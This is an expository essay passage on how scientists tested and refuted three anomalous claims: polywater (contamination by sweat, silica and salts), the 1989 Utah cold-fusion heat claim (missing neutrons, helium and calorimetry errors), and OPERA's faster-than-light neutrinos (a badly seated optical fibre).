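Rousseau ran the most famous experiment in June 1970. He had read about the 25 Soviet samples, so he played a hard game of handball, wrung out his T-shirt and evaporated the sweat to a gummy residue. Its infrared spectrum was very similar to that of polywater. He published the comparison in *Science* in January 1971. In a paper in the same issue, he, Robert Davis of Purdue University and another colleague used electron spectroscopy to show that their polywater was a complex mixture of salts with little water.

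The main argument for a new substance had been that polywater's spectrum matched nothing known. Rousseau matched it to the spectrum of sweat, which is found in every laboratory. This undermined the argument, though it did not prove that sweat had got into every tube.

### More than one contaminant

Chemists found different substances in different samples of polywater, although popular accounts often say that it was sweat. Slate, for example, attributes its properties entirely to sodium lactate, a salt found in sweat. But one American group found mostly sodium, boron and oxygen in its samples, and another found silicon and sodium. Manning's group found about three times as much silicon as sodium in the solid part of its liquid, whose infrared spectrum closely resembled that of a silica sol, a suspension of extremely fine silica particles in water. Gardiner, Mansfield and Willing (1971), in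 *The spectra of polywater*, thought that carbonates and salts of simple organic acids fitted better and could have come from handling the tubes. They got no polywater if they steamed the apparatus thoroughly first.

The name "polywater" probably covered several different solutions. In an assessment hosted by London South Bank University, the water scientist Martin Chaplin considers sweat very unlikely in the original Soviet experiments but possible in samples that other laboratories later made in a hurry. He notes that some samples contained only silica. The Canadian explanation is also incomplete, because 0.1% of dissolved silica would lower the freezing point of water by only a few hundredths of a degree. Samples that stayed liquid at −40°C must have been either far more concentrated or supercooled, meaning that they were below their freezing point but no ice crystal had started to form.

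Chemists kept underestimating how easily impurities spread. At the Battelle laboratories in Ohio, a team soaked about 500 glass capillaries in fresh water for a week at a time, and it took 15 washes before the water carried off no measurable residue. Battelle's *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (1972) concludes that most anomalous water consisted of substances extracted from the glass or left behind by the water. In Lippincott's laboratory, samples left standing slowly developed the spectrum of sodium trifluoroacetate. His group had used trifluoroacetic acid in unrelated work two years earlier, and enough of it remained to form crystals in clean solutions.

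Deryagin's arguments for purity were weaker than they looked. A silica sol can be distilled, so distilling the liquid did not prove it was pure. Quartz does dissolve too little in ordinary conditions to supply all the silica, and Penny notes that how the silica got into the samples was still an open question in 1981, when Felix Franks published the standard history of polywater. Manning's group suggested that strong surface forces in very narrow pores help water dissolve the glass. Chemists could reject polywater without settling this question because they had found the silica in the samples.

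Lippincott gradually gave up the idea that polywater was a polymer of water. *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials*, his report to the Pentagon's research agency (Lippincott, 1971), listed six serious problems with his interpretation, including the missing shift with heavy water and the anomalous residues left even by acetone-like liquids. He had also obtained a polywater-like material from tubes in direct contact with liquid water, although polywater was supposed to form only from vapour. He now called a polymer of water extremely unlikely. The $103,340 contract for this work had started on 1 February 1971, just after Rousseau's paper on sweat came out.

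Deryagin held out until August 1973, when he and his colleague Churaev wrote in *Nature* that impurities caused the anomalous properties. The impurities varied with the method of preparation but always included silicon. According to Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973), his group had examined its own samples with an electron probe, which identifies elements in a speck of material, and had found silicon or other impurities in even the cleanest. He could therefore no longer argue that only other people's samples were contaminated.

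### Donahoe's warning

In October 1969, before polywater was discredited, *Nature* printed a letter from Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania. He called polywater "the most dangerous material on earth" and wanted scientists to treat it like a deadly virus until someone had shown that it was safe. Deryagin thought polywater was more stable than ordinary water. If so, Donahoe argued, a little polywater that escaped from a laboratory might act as a seed, as a crystal does in a saturated solution, and turn the water around it into more polywater. The process could spread through the oceans and leave the earth as lifeless as Venus. Kurt Vonnegut had described a similar disaster six years earlier in his novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a form of ice freezes all the water it touches. Newspapers took up the story, and Stromberg received letters accusing him of destroying the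 world.

*Nature* published at least three replies to Donahoe. One came from a group that included the British physicist J. D. Bernal, who had told Deryagin that anomalous water was the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century. The standard answer was that water has been in contact with quartz in cracks and sand for as long as there have been oceans. If quartz helps to make polywater, and polywater is stable enough to spread, the oceans should have turned into it long ago.

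That argument cost nothing and was fairly strong, but it did not rule out the possibility that only a freshly drawn tube, and never natural quartz, produces the first seed. Manning's group considered something close to this, a form of water that is less stable than ordinary water but cannot easily change back once a glass surface has produced it. But polywater of that sort would not spread, because ordinary water would have no tendency to turn into it. The danger Donahoe described required a substance that spreads by itself but that nothing in nature had ever produced. Lippincott told Time that the risk was slight, in his view, but that people should handle polywater with care until they knew more.

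The chemist Joel Hildebrand turned the same reasoning against polywater itself. If silica helped it to form, he wrote in 1970, it was hard to see why any ordinary water was left on earth. The survival of the oceans was thus evidence against both the catastrophe and the stable polymer that was supposed to cause it. Nobody had to settle how strong this evidence was, because Donahoe's warning depended on polywater existing and no longer applied once chemists had found salt and silica in the tubes.

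### How long it took

Eleven years passed between Fedyakin's first paper and Deryagin's concession, but for most Western scientists the affair lasted less than two years. The *Science* paper of June 1969 brought polywater to wide attention in the West. Rousseau and Porto published their analysis nine months later. Rousseau's sweat paper appeared within nineteen months of the *Science* paper, and by then Lippincott and Stromberg had already expressed their doubts.

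The number of publications follows the later date. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 445 publications on polywater between 1962 and 1974, of which 299 appeared in journals covered by the main citation index:

| Years | Publications |
|---|---|
| 1962–1968 | 55 |
| 1969 | 55 |
| 1970 | 132 |
| 1971 | 129 |
| 1972 | 56 |
| 1973 | 13 |
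| 1974 | 5 |

Scientists published as much about polywater in 1969 as in the previous seven years together. In *Pathological Water Science*, Elton and Spencer (2020) give a total of more than 500 publications, with over 160 in 1970 alone. Their total is higher than Ackermann's, perhaps partly because Ackermann left out the popular press and duplicate entries. They draw on earlier counts, including the one Bennion and Neuton (1976) used in *The Epidemiology of Research on "Anomalous Water"*. Bennion and Neuton tried to fit the rise and fall in publications with a mathematical model of an epidemic and found that they needed a more refined one. Both Ackermann's total and Elton and Spencer's include work by critics. More than half of the publications Ackermann counted date from 1970 and 1971, when the evidence for contamination was already coming out, so much of the peak consists of people arguing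 about the claim or refuting it.

Those critics may have lost citations by writing about polywater. The economist Arthur Diamond compared scientists who had written about it with others who had not. In a passage quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, he reports that writing about polywater, for or against, was followed by fewer citations later on, a loss he valued at roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a career. Scientists who wrote about it were no more likely to leave university jobs. If he is right, even a correct null result can reduce its author's later citations, though this may be due less to a damaged reputation than to the months spent on a subject that nobody would cite again.

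## Cold fusion in 1989: looking for the radiation that fusion must produce

Scientists who doubted cold fusion in 1989 could buy most of what they needed to test it, whereas polywater had been so scarce that for years chemists could hardly analyse it. According to Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, scores of research groups were ready to confirm or deny the claim within two months. They did not have to settle whether Fleischmann and Pons had measured their heat correctly, because nuclei that fuse must give off particles or leave new elements behind, and physicists had long known how to detect tiny amounts of both.

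### The Utah cell

Fleischmann, of the University of Southampton, and Pons, of the University of Utah, announced their result at a press conference in Utah on 23 March 1989. Goodstein (1994), in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, writes that they feared Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, would announce first. Jones was working with similar cells but claimed only a small number of neutrons and no measurable heat. Pons told a newspaper that his palladium gave out about four and a half times the energy he put in.

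Fleischmann and Pons (1989), in *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, describe a glass vacuum flask of heavy water, with a lithium compound added to carry the current. The negative electrode, or cathode, was a palladium rod 10 centimetres long and 1 to 4 millimetres thick. It stood in the middle of the flask, with a platinum wire wound around it as the positive electrode. The current split the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbled off at the platinum, and deuterium, which soaked into the palladium until the metal was full. Palladium can absorb seven or eight deuterium atoms for every ten of its own.

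Fleischmann and Pons thought this might force the nuclei close enough together to fuse. They calculated that compressing deuterium gas to get the same effect would take more than 10²⁶ atmospheres. A panel that reviewed the subject for the US Department of Energy disagreed. It pointed out in the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989) that palladium takes up as much deuterium from gas at about 15,000 atmospheres. Deuterium nuclei in the metal are also at least 0.17 nanometres apart, compared with 0.074 in a molecule of the gas. Even at the spacing in the molecule, a mass of deuterium equal to the sun's would produce only about one fusion a year.

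Fleischmann and Pons nevertheless reported more than 10 watts of unexplained heat per cubic centimetre of palladium for over 120 hours. They thought it inconceivable that anything but a nuclear process could supply so much heat. In one experiment, a palladium cube partly melted and destroyed the cell and part of the fume cupboard around it.

### How they inferred the heat

Their calorimeter, the apparatus for measuring heat, worked like a leaky thermos flask. It stood in a water bath at a constant temperature, so the hotter the cell became, the faster it lost heat to the bath. They switched on a heater of known power inside the cell to measure how many watts it lost for each degree of difference between the cell and the bath. They could then calculate the cell's heat output from its temperature.

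They then had to compare this output with the electricity supplied. Some of the electrical energy leaves the cell in the deuterium and oxygen gas, which would release it again if the two recombined into heavy water. This accounts for 1.54 volts of the cell's voltage, so the calculation was:

excess power = heat given off − current × (cell voltage − 1.54 volts)

Their tables imply the following figures for a 4-millimetre rod at a medium current. The cell used about 3.9 watts of electricity. If 1.2 watts left with the gas, 2.7 watts should have turned into heat. The cell gave off about 4.4 watts of heat, so they reported an excess of 1.75 watts. The heat exceeded the electricity supplied by only half a watt, and the rest of the reported excess depended on the 1.2 watts really having left with the gas.

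The paper also projects far larger gains, up to 1,224% of the input in the first version and 839% after corrections, for a cell that would run on a different chemical reaction at only 0.5 volts. Nathan Lewis, a chemist at Caltech, thought this voltage was about six times too low.

### What a watt of fusion should produce

A deuterium nucleus consists of one proton and one neutron. When two of them fuse, they briefly form a helium-4 nucleus with so much spare energy that it almost always breaks in two. Physicists had measured the results for decades:

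| Products | Energy released (MeV) | Share of reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.27 | About half |
| Tritium and a proton | 4.03 | About half |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | 23.85 | Roughly one in ten million |

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen. An MeV, or million electronvolts, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The two common reactions release 3.65 MeV on average, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so a watt of fusion requires about 1.7 trillion reactions a second. Half of these reactions produce a neutron, giving about 850 billion neutrons a second.

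Fleischmann and Pons measured the neutrons from a 4-millimetre rod at the same current as in the example above. If fusion had been producing 1.75 watts, the rod should have emitted about 1.5 trillion neutrons a second. They reported about 40,000, nearly 40 million times too few. Physics Today gave the shortfall as a factor of a billion, apparently because it started from the highest heat Fleischmann and Pons reported.

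If the cell had emitted 1.5 trillion neutrons a second, a person standing a metre away without shielding would probably have received a fatal dose within a few hours. The water bath would have stopped many of the neutrons, but not nearly enough to make it safe. On the evening of the press conference, a fellow physicist at Caltech told Goodstein that Pons and Fleischmann would both be dead if their claim were true.

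The two chemists' good health was therefore a free and decisive test of ordinary fusion. They in effect accepted the result, since their paper concludes that the known reactions were only a small part of what was happening and that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. In Duhem's terms, they gave up the auxiliary assumption that fusion has the same products in palladium as everywhere else. The missing neutrons then no longer counted against them, but each way fusion could occur without neutrons has consequences that other people could check.

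If nearly all the reactions produced tritium and a proton, the tritium nuclei would start out fast enough to fuse with deuterium nuclei. The panel calculated that this would produce one neutron for every 10,000 to 50,000 tritium nuclei, so a watt of fusion power would still produce at least 30 million neutrons a second. The protons would also be detectable. Price, Barwick and colleagues (1989), in *Search for Energetic-Charged-Particle Emission from Deuterated Ti and Pd Foils*, looked for fast charged particles with plastic that records their tracks, and found only those from traces of heavy elements in the metal.

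If nearly all the reactions instead produced helium-4, and the metal somehow absorbed the energy as heat before a gamma ray could carry it off, each watt would still leave behind about 260 billion helium atoms a second. Goodstein thought this absorption impossible because a metal crystal responds about a billion times too slowly. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested for helium in two palladium wires from a group at Texas A&M University, which claimed they had produced about 40 milliwatts of excess heat. A hundred hours at that power would have made roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ atoms of helium-4. Livermore found none, although it could have detected as few as 5 × 10⁸.

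Helium that formed on the surface of the metal could have escaped with the gas, where it was much harder to detect. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that analysed the gas from its own cell could have missed the helium from fusion producing as much as 28 watts per cubic centimetre. But Fleischmann and Pons had found that the heat increased with the volume of the rod, which implies that the reaction happened inside the metal, where helium would stay trapped.

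### Caltech, MIT, Harwell and Pons's own laboratory

Lewis's group at Caltech started the day after the press conference. Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989) describes how two young researchers found some palladium wire, bought a $60 bottle of heavy water and built a cell for fun. Lewis gave them one day, but the work lasted six weeks. Caltech physicists had a neutron detector for studying the reactions inside stars that was 100,000 times as sensitive as the one in Utah.

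At first, the Caltech group knew the recipe only from news reports and rumours, and they guessed the lithium compound wrong twice before a fax of the Utah paper reached them. They tried thin wires and thick rods, baked the palladium to drive out gas, and stayed up most of a night casting new electrodes because of a rumour that only cast metal worked. One cell that matched Utah's in its palladium, solution and current ran for more than 450 hours. Lewis and colleagues (1989), in *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium*, reported no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium. Their upper limit on neutron emission was less than a fifth of the rate Jones had claimed. A watt of ordinary fusion would have produced neutrons at several trillion times that limit.

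Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues at MIT ran two matched cells for about 200 hours, one with heavy water and one with ordinary water (*Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates*, 1989). A heater kept each cell at a constant temperature, so any extra heat from the palladium would have reduced the power the heater needed. They found no significant difference between the cells. This was a limited test of the heat claim, because the smallest excess the method could detect was 40 milliwatts and the Utah figures predicted only 79 for such a thin rod. They also had to subtract a slow drift as the liquid level fell. The neutron test was much stronger. In their first experiments, which used thicker rods, the Utah neutron rate would have raised the count to about a hundred times the background, but the count did not change.

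Richard Petrasso and others on the MIT team also examined the Utah evidence for neutrons. A neutron entering water slows down until a hydrogen nucleus captures it and emits a gamma ray of 2.22 MeV. Fleischmann and Pons had published a peak at about this energy. The MIT team put a neutron source in a tank of water and recorded the peak it produced for comparison. The Utah peak was about half as wide as the narrowest peak that kind of detector could produce. It also lacked the shoulder at 1.99 MeV that gamma rays cause when they leave only part of their energy in the detector.

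Fleischmann and Pons replied with a fuller spectrum and now put the peak at about 2.5 MeV, although they could not name a reaction to explain it. Petrasso's team recalibrated the spectrum using the known lines of natural radioactivity, placed the peak at 2.8 MeV and attributed it to a defect in the instrument. The reading at 2.22 MeV, where neutrons would have shown up, was the same over the cell as over a sink 5 metres away. The cell could therefore have emitted at most about 400 neutrons a second, while Utah said it was producing 1.7 to 1.8 watts. Like Wood's tests in Nancy, this one used the claimants' own apparatus, so nobody could blame the result on a faulty copy. At a meeting in Los Angeles in May, Pons admitted to errors in the neutron results but stood by the heat measurements.

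David Williams's team at Harwell, a British atomic energy laboratory, ran 11 cells for up to 33 days, using palladium rods, beads, ribbons and cast pieces. Unlike most groups, they ran more controls than test cells, with 14 that used ordinary water or replaced the palladium with platinum. They found no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or gamma rays.

Physicists from the University of Utah then took detectors into Pons's laboratory and reported their results in *Limits on the emission of neutrons, γ-rays, electrons and protons* (Salamon, Wrenn and colleagues, 1990). They looked for the 2.22 MeV gamma rays that the water bath would emit when it captured neutrons, and calculated that it would capture 62% of those from one of the cells. They also placed uranium foils against plastic sheets, because a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic. Finally, they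 searched for the gamma rays that palladium emits when fast protons hit it, which would have revealed the tritium reaction even if no neutrons came out. They watched for neutrons for 67 hours and for gamma rays for more than 800, and saw nothing above background, which meant that no cell could have been emitting more than about one neutron a second.

A defender could still reply that the cells were producing no excess heat at the time. Panel members visited the Utah laboratory and several others that reported excess heat, but during these visits they never saw a working cell that anyone claimed was producing it.

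### Confirmations that did not last

In April 1989 several laboratories announced that they had confirmed some part of the claim. A team at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, then withdrew the result after finding that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. Many other groups, like MIT, used counters filled with boron trifluoride, some of which responded to humidity or vibration. One group at Texas A&M announced 20% to 80% excess energy on 11 April and had retracted the claim by the time the panel visited in June. A Utah chemist who reported helium had detected helium from the air.

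Francesco Scaramuzzi's group at the Frascati laboratory near Rome left out the electrolysis. They sealed titanium shavings in deuterium gas under pressure, changed the temperature and recorded bursts of neutrons. The Italian parliament had been holding up the money for Scaramuzzi's agency, and approved it within days of his press conference. Neither his own laboratory nor a sensitive experiment by Yale, Brookhaven and Brigham Young later confirmed such bursts.

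Positive results probably came out first because they took less work. A group that saw extra counts could announce them the same day, but a group that saw none had to show that its detector worked and that it had followed the recipe. Caltech had several false alarms. A Geiger counter near one cell clicked faster whenever a certain researcher stepped forward, and the group traced the radiation to the luminous paint on his watch. A cell seemed to heat up because its thermometer had a dying battery. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *ERAB Summary DOE Labs* (1989) lists similar trouble at Sandia National Laboratories, where detectors sometimes registered false bursts, although cells ran for up to 45 days without producing heat or neutrons.

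Jones's much smaller claim was harder to test, because about one neutron every ten seconds is easy to confuse with the background from cosmic rays. Gai and colleagues (1989), in *Upper limits on neutron and γ-ray emission from cold fusion*, ran cells for up to two weeks with a very low background and found that any neutron emission was at least 50 times below the rate he reported. His claim would have mattered to physicists if true, but it offered no useful energy and did not explain the Utah heat.

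### Errors in the heat measurements

Some groups did not withdraw their reports of heat. In papers published or ready for publication, the panel found five groups that reported excess heat and thirteen that reported none. The panel could not explain the difference by materials or operating conditions, but it found weaknesses in every positive report it could study in detail.

One possible error was recombination. If deuterium and oxygen turn back into heavy water inside the cell, they release energy that the calculation assumes has left with the gas. In seven of the nine cases in the Utah table, the reported excess was smaller than the heat that full recombination would supply. Fleischmann and Pons reasonably answered that they had to top up their cells at the rate expected if no gas recombined. Many other groups guarded against this error by measuring how much gas came off, but some did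 not measure it, or did not measure it precisely enough. Experimenters can avoid the problem by sealing the cell and deliberately recombining all the gas inside it, and most of those who did so found no excess heat.

Poor mixing was another possible source of error. The Utah cells relied mainly on gas bubbles to mix the liquid, and a thermometer in a warm spot would have made the whole cell seem hotter than it was. Researchers at Caltech built a replica from newspaper photographs and found that the temperature varied from place to place. But Albagli and colleagues found that bubbles mixed their cell well enough at currents above about 18 milliamperes per square centimetre. The Utah rods ran at 8, 64 and 512, and gave the most heat at 512, so poor mixing may not explain the largest results.

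Calibration errors could have affected the results at any current. A cell does not lose heat in exact proportion to its temperature, but most of the groups that reported excess heat assumed that it did. The panel calculated that an error of a few per cent from this assumption would eliminate the excess heat in nearly every positive report.

A control cell with ordinary water could have caught many of these errors, because its chemistry is almost the same but it contains hardly any deuterium. The Utah paper gives no such comparison for heat. In April, Europhysics News (1989) called this a pity, but still described faulty measurements as the least likely explanation. The panel found no positive report with as many controls as test cells. That is a serious flaw when the effect comes and goes. Suppose one cell in ten gives a false reading of heat, whatever water it contains. A laboratory with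 ten heavy-water cells then has a 65% chance of seeing heat at least once, while a single control has a 90% chance of showing none.

Even a good set of controls could mislead researchers. A solution of the lithium compound in heavy water conducts electricity only about half as well as its equivalent in ordinary water, so two cells at the same voltage carry different currents. With some ways of plotting the results, this difference alone makes the heavy-water cell appear to produce extra heat.

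### Baltimore and the panel's report

On 26 April Fleischmann and Pons appeared before a committee of the US House of Representatives, where the University of Utah's president proposed a $25 million cold fusion centre. The Caltech group had planned to publish before speaking in public, but changed its plan because of the hearing. On 1 May, 39 days after the Utah press conference, Caltech's Steven Koonin explained to the American Physical Society in Baltimore why theory did not support the claim, and blamed the Utah result on "incompetence and perhaps delusion". His colleague Lewis then presented the group's null results.

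Most of the roughly 40 talks at the special session reported finding nothing. In *Baltimore Cold Fusion Sessions Abstracts*, for example, Hirosky and colleagues at the University of Rochester report that they ran a cell for five days and set a neutron limit 40,000 times below the Utah rate. Goodstein, a friend of the Caltech speakers, thinks cold fusion was finished for all practical purposes that night. That may be true among physicists, but a week later several chemists told the Electrochemical Society in Los Angeles that they too had measured excess heat.

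The Energy Department's panel largely agreed with the physicists. In July, it called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive" in a draft of its interim report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. In its final report in November, the panel concluded that the experiments gave no convincing evidence of a useful energy source, or of any link between the reported heat and a nuclear process. Fusion of this kind would contradict half a century of nuclear physics. The panel opposed special funding and new research centres, but was open to modest support for careful experiments within existing budgets. It did not claim to have disproved every report, partly because believers said the effect was unreliable. A few large bursts of heat also remained unexplained, and nobody had given the panel a written account of them.

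### Where the test was cheap and where it was not

Cold fusion was cheap to test mainly because laboratories already had the expensive parts. Many chemistry departments had power supplies, glassblowers and calorimeters, and many physics departments had neutron and gamma-ray detectors. The claim was also so famous that researchers didn't have to justify spending a few weeks on it. Caltech's provost gave Lewis money for supplies when he asked, and a geologist the group had never met lent them a furnace for the same night.

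Even so, testing the claim took more than building a cell from a newspaper story. Palladium sold out, and Lewis had to track down what he believed was the last piece in southern California, a thin rod that cost $120. A thick rod took more than a day to fill with deuterium, and each new rumour about the recipe meant starting again. Few chemists knew how to measure low levels of neutrons, and few nuclear physicists knew any electrochemistry. About 20 people worked on the Caltech effort at its peak. The panel estimated that Americans had spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion experiments by November.

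Most of these difficulties affected people who were trying to produce the heat themselves. Petrasso's team discredited the gamma-ray peak using only a neutron source, a tank of water and the published Utah spectra, and Livermore needed only a few hundredths of a gram of wire from a laboratory that had already reported the heat.

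## The OPERA neutrinos: searching the apparatus for the error

Only a few experiments in the world could time a neutrino, whereas scores of laboratories could build a cold fusion cell. Neutrinos have no electric charge and almost no mass, and nearly all of them pass through the earth. OPERA detected a few of those that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent through the rock towards Gran Sasso. Its main purpose was to observe neutrinos changing from one type to another on the way. Measuring their speed was a secondary aim, and a surprise seemed unlikely because neutrinos of this energy should be slower than light by less than one part in 10¹⁹.

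### Timing a neutrino over 730 kilometres

Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, put the distance from their timing point at CERN to the detector at 731,278 metres, give or take 20 centimetres. Surveyors had used GPS to fix reference points at both ends of the road tunnel through the mountain, then measured underground from those points. The GPS equipment at Gran Sasso was sensitive enough to show that the April 2009 earthquake had moved the laboratory by 7 centimetres. Light in a vacuum would cover the distance in 2,439,281 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

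The travel time was harder to measure. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in bursts that lasted 10,500 nanoseconds. Any proton in a burst could have produced the neutrino that OPERA detected, so the team could not time neutrinos one by one. Instead, it recorded how the intensity of each burst rose and fell over time, and added up these shapes for all the bursts that had led to a detection. The arrival times of the 16,111 detected neutrinos should form the same shape, shifted by the travel time. The team slid one shape over the other until they matched best, which gave the shift to within about 7 nanoseconds.

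The clocks at the two ends also had to agree. Ordinary GPS receivers would have left an uncertainty of about 100 nanoseconds, so CERN and Gran Sasso installed identical precision receivers, each with a caesium atomic clock. Both receivers observed the same satellites at the same moment, a method called common view, so any error in a satellite's clock affected both ends equally and cancelled out. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the receivers. Its German counterpart checked the link with a portable device and found a difference of 2.3 nanoseconds.

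GPS signals could not reach OPERA's detector under a mountain, so equipment on the surface kept its master clock in step by sending a pulse of laser light down 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre every millisecond. The team measured the pulse's travel time as 40,996 nanoseconds and allowed for it.

The analysis was blind. The team first ran it with incomplete settings from 2006, which made the neutrinos appear an implausible 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. It applied the proper corrections, totalling 987.8 nanoseconds, only after calibrating everything. In September 2011 it announced that the corrected data still showed the neutrinos arriving 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a lead of 18 metres. The statistical error was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic error 7.4.

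The result was six standard deviations from zero. If the stated errors were right, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred million attempts. The team listed twelve sources of systematic error and allowed one nanosecond for the fibre, but the calculation could not account for errors they had left out or underestimated. Blinding had been enough to expose N-rays, but it could not expose this error, because nobody's expectations had caused it.

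Adam and colleagues did not propose a theory of how neutrinos could travel faster than light. They wrote that they would keep looking for an unknown effect that might explain the anomaly, and they shared the result with other physicists, hoping someone would find the mistake.

### Tests that cost only thought

*The Phantom of the OPERA* (2011), which appeared in November, counts over a hundred papers about the anomaly since September. Some proposed new physics to explain it, while others compared the claim with existing data.

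The best-known comparison used a supernova whose light and neutrinos reached the earth in February 1987 from the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 168,000 light years away. OPERA's neutrinos seemed to exceed the speed of light by a fraction of 2.48 × 10⁻⁵. At that speed, the supernova's neutrinos would have arrived about 4.2 years before its light (168,000 × 2.48 × 10⁻⁵). Detectors registered them on 23 February, and astronomers saw the supernova the next day. Even this short lead does not require extra speed, because neutrinos escape from a collapsing star before the explosion reaches its surface and brightens it. Physicists used the supernova to limit any excess over the speed of light to a fraction of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a lead of about three hours.

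The argument has a gap, because the supernova's neutrinos had energies of around 0.01 GeV and OPERA's averaged 17 GeV. Someone who believed OPERA could say that only energetic neutrinos travel faster than light. The excess speed would then have to be at least 12,000 times smaller at the supernova's energy than at OPERA's. If it grew as a fixed power of the energy, it would also have to roughly quadruple between the two halves of OPERA's own data, which averaged 13.9 and 42.9 GeV. The team measured early arrivals of 53 nanoseconds for the lower half and 67 for the upper, each with an error of about 18. These results fit a constant excess much better than one that quadruples, although errors of that size leave some room for doubt.

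In 2007 the American experiment MINOS measured a speed for neutrinos of about 3 GeV that exceeded the speed of light by a fraction of (5.1 ± 2.9) × 10⁻⁵. That result is about three times as probable if neutrinos travel at the speed OPERA later reported as if they travel at the speed of light, which is weak evidence for OPERA's result by the standards of this field.

A week after the announcement, Cohen and Glashow (2011), two theorists at Boston University, made a stronger argument in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*. A charged particle that travels through water faster than light does there gives off a bluish glow called Cherenkov radiation, and they worked out the equivalent for a neutrino. A neutrino has no charge, but it interacts through the weak nuclear force, so one moving faster than light does in empty space should lose energy by creating pairs of electrons and positrons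 (the electron's antiparticle). At the speed OPERA reported, any neutrino above about 140 MeV could do this, and each pair would carry off about three quarters of the neutrino's energy.

The rate of loss rises with the sixth power of the energy, so the most energetic neutrinos lose energy by far the fastest. Cohen and Glashow's result for the whole journey amounts to:

1/*E*⁵ = 1/*E*₀⁵ + 1/*E*ₜ⁵

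Here *E*₀ is the neutrino's energy when it leaves CERN, *E* is its energy at Gran Sasso, and *E*ₜ is a limit that depends on the speed and the distance, about 12.5 GeV in this case. A neutrino that set out with 20 GeV would arrive with about 12.3 GeV, and one that set out with 40 GeV with just under 12.5 GeV. But the more than 5,000 neutrinos whose energy OPERA could measure averaged 28 GeV, so OPERA's own data contradicted the speed it had reported.

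The formula treats the loss as gradual, when a neutrino would really lose its energy in a few large steps. Some might not have taken the first step before they reached Gran Sasso. *Tests of Lorentz invariance* (2013) notes that Cohen and Glashow did not adjust for the limited length of the journey, but accepts their physics and their conclusion about OPERA. ICARUS, a detector in the same laboratory that held 760 tonnes of liquid argon, had meanwhile dealt with the problem by simulating the journey step by step. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2011), in *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos*, compared the simulation with neutrinos that ICARUS had already recorded from the same beam:

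| | Expected at the speed of light | Expected at OPERA's speed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino collisions that produced a muon | 315 | 98 | 308 |
| Those that left more than 25 GeV in the detector | 18 | Fewer than 0.000001 | 25 |
| Electron–positron pairs | 0 | 7.4 million | 0 |

Someone could still defend the result by changing the theory. The calculation assumes that energy and momentum behave in the usual way, and *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011) describes a kind of faster-than-light neutrino that would emit no pairs. *On the generality of the Cohen and Glashow constraints* (2011) replies that the conclusion follows from very general assumptions and that experiments could test the few exceptions. *Interpreting OPERA results on superluminal neutrino* (2011) found that OPERA could be right without contradicting other tests of relativity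 with neutrinos, but only under very particular assumptions. Fleischmann and Pons had defended their result in a similar way when they attributed their heat to an unknown nuclear process, but the OPERA collaboration did not try to do this.

These arguments took little effort and were close to decisive, but they did not show where the mistake was. Few scientists needed persuading anyway. The physicist Matt Strassler, who followed the affair on his blog, could not recall talking to a serious scientist who thought the result was likely to be correct.

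### The short-pulse rerun

One possible source of error was the statistical matching of long proton bursts with neutrino arrivals. From 22 October to 6 November 2011, CERN tested this by sending protons in pulses only 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so that OPERA could trace each neutrino to its own pulse. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual and yielded only 20 usable neutrinos, but these were enough for the test. On average they arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 3.7 nanoseconds. A new analysis of the original data gave a similar figure, 57.8 nanoseconds.

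The rerun tested the statistics well and largely ruled out a statistical error. It could not test the clock, because OPERA still received its time signal through the same fibre. In Peirce's terms, the rerun left any constant error in place. If the fault lay in the timing equipment, both results would have come out about 60 nanoseconds early, so their agreement, which looked like a successful replication, did not rule out such a fault.

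### The fibre and the clock

Until November the team mostly checked its analysis, including its use of relativity. Strassler (2012) reports in *OPERA* that the team turned to the timing equipment only in December. Between 6 and 8 December it measured the delay between a pulse leaving the GPS equipment on the surface and the master clock sending out its signal. The delay had been about 41,000 nanoseconds in 2006 and 2007, and nobody had measured it since. It was now about 41,075 nanoseconds.

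The team found that the fibre was not fully screwed into the box that turned its light into an electrical signal. When a laser pulse enters this box, a voltage builds up over roughly 100 nanoseconds, and the master clock registers the pulse when the voltage reaches 5 volts. With the fibre slightly out of place, less light got in, so the voltage rose more slowly and reached 5 volts about 73 nanoseconds late. The master clock therefore ran behind by that amount and gave each neutrino an arrival time that was too early, which made its travel time look too short. On 13 December the team screwed the fibre in properly, and the delay returned to its old value.

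The badly seated fibre delayed the pulses by about the same amount year after year. Newspapers wrote about a loose wire, which is misleading because a loose electrical wire tends to make equipment behave erratically, and the team might have noticed the scatter in its data.

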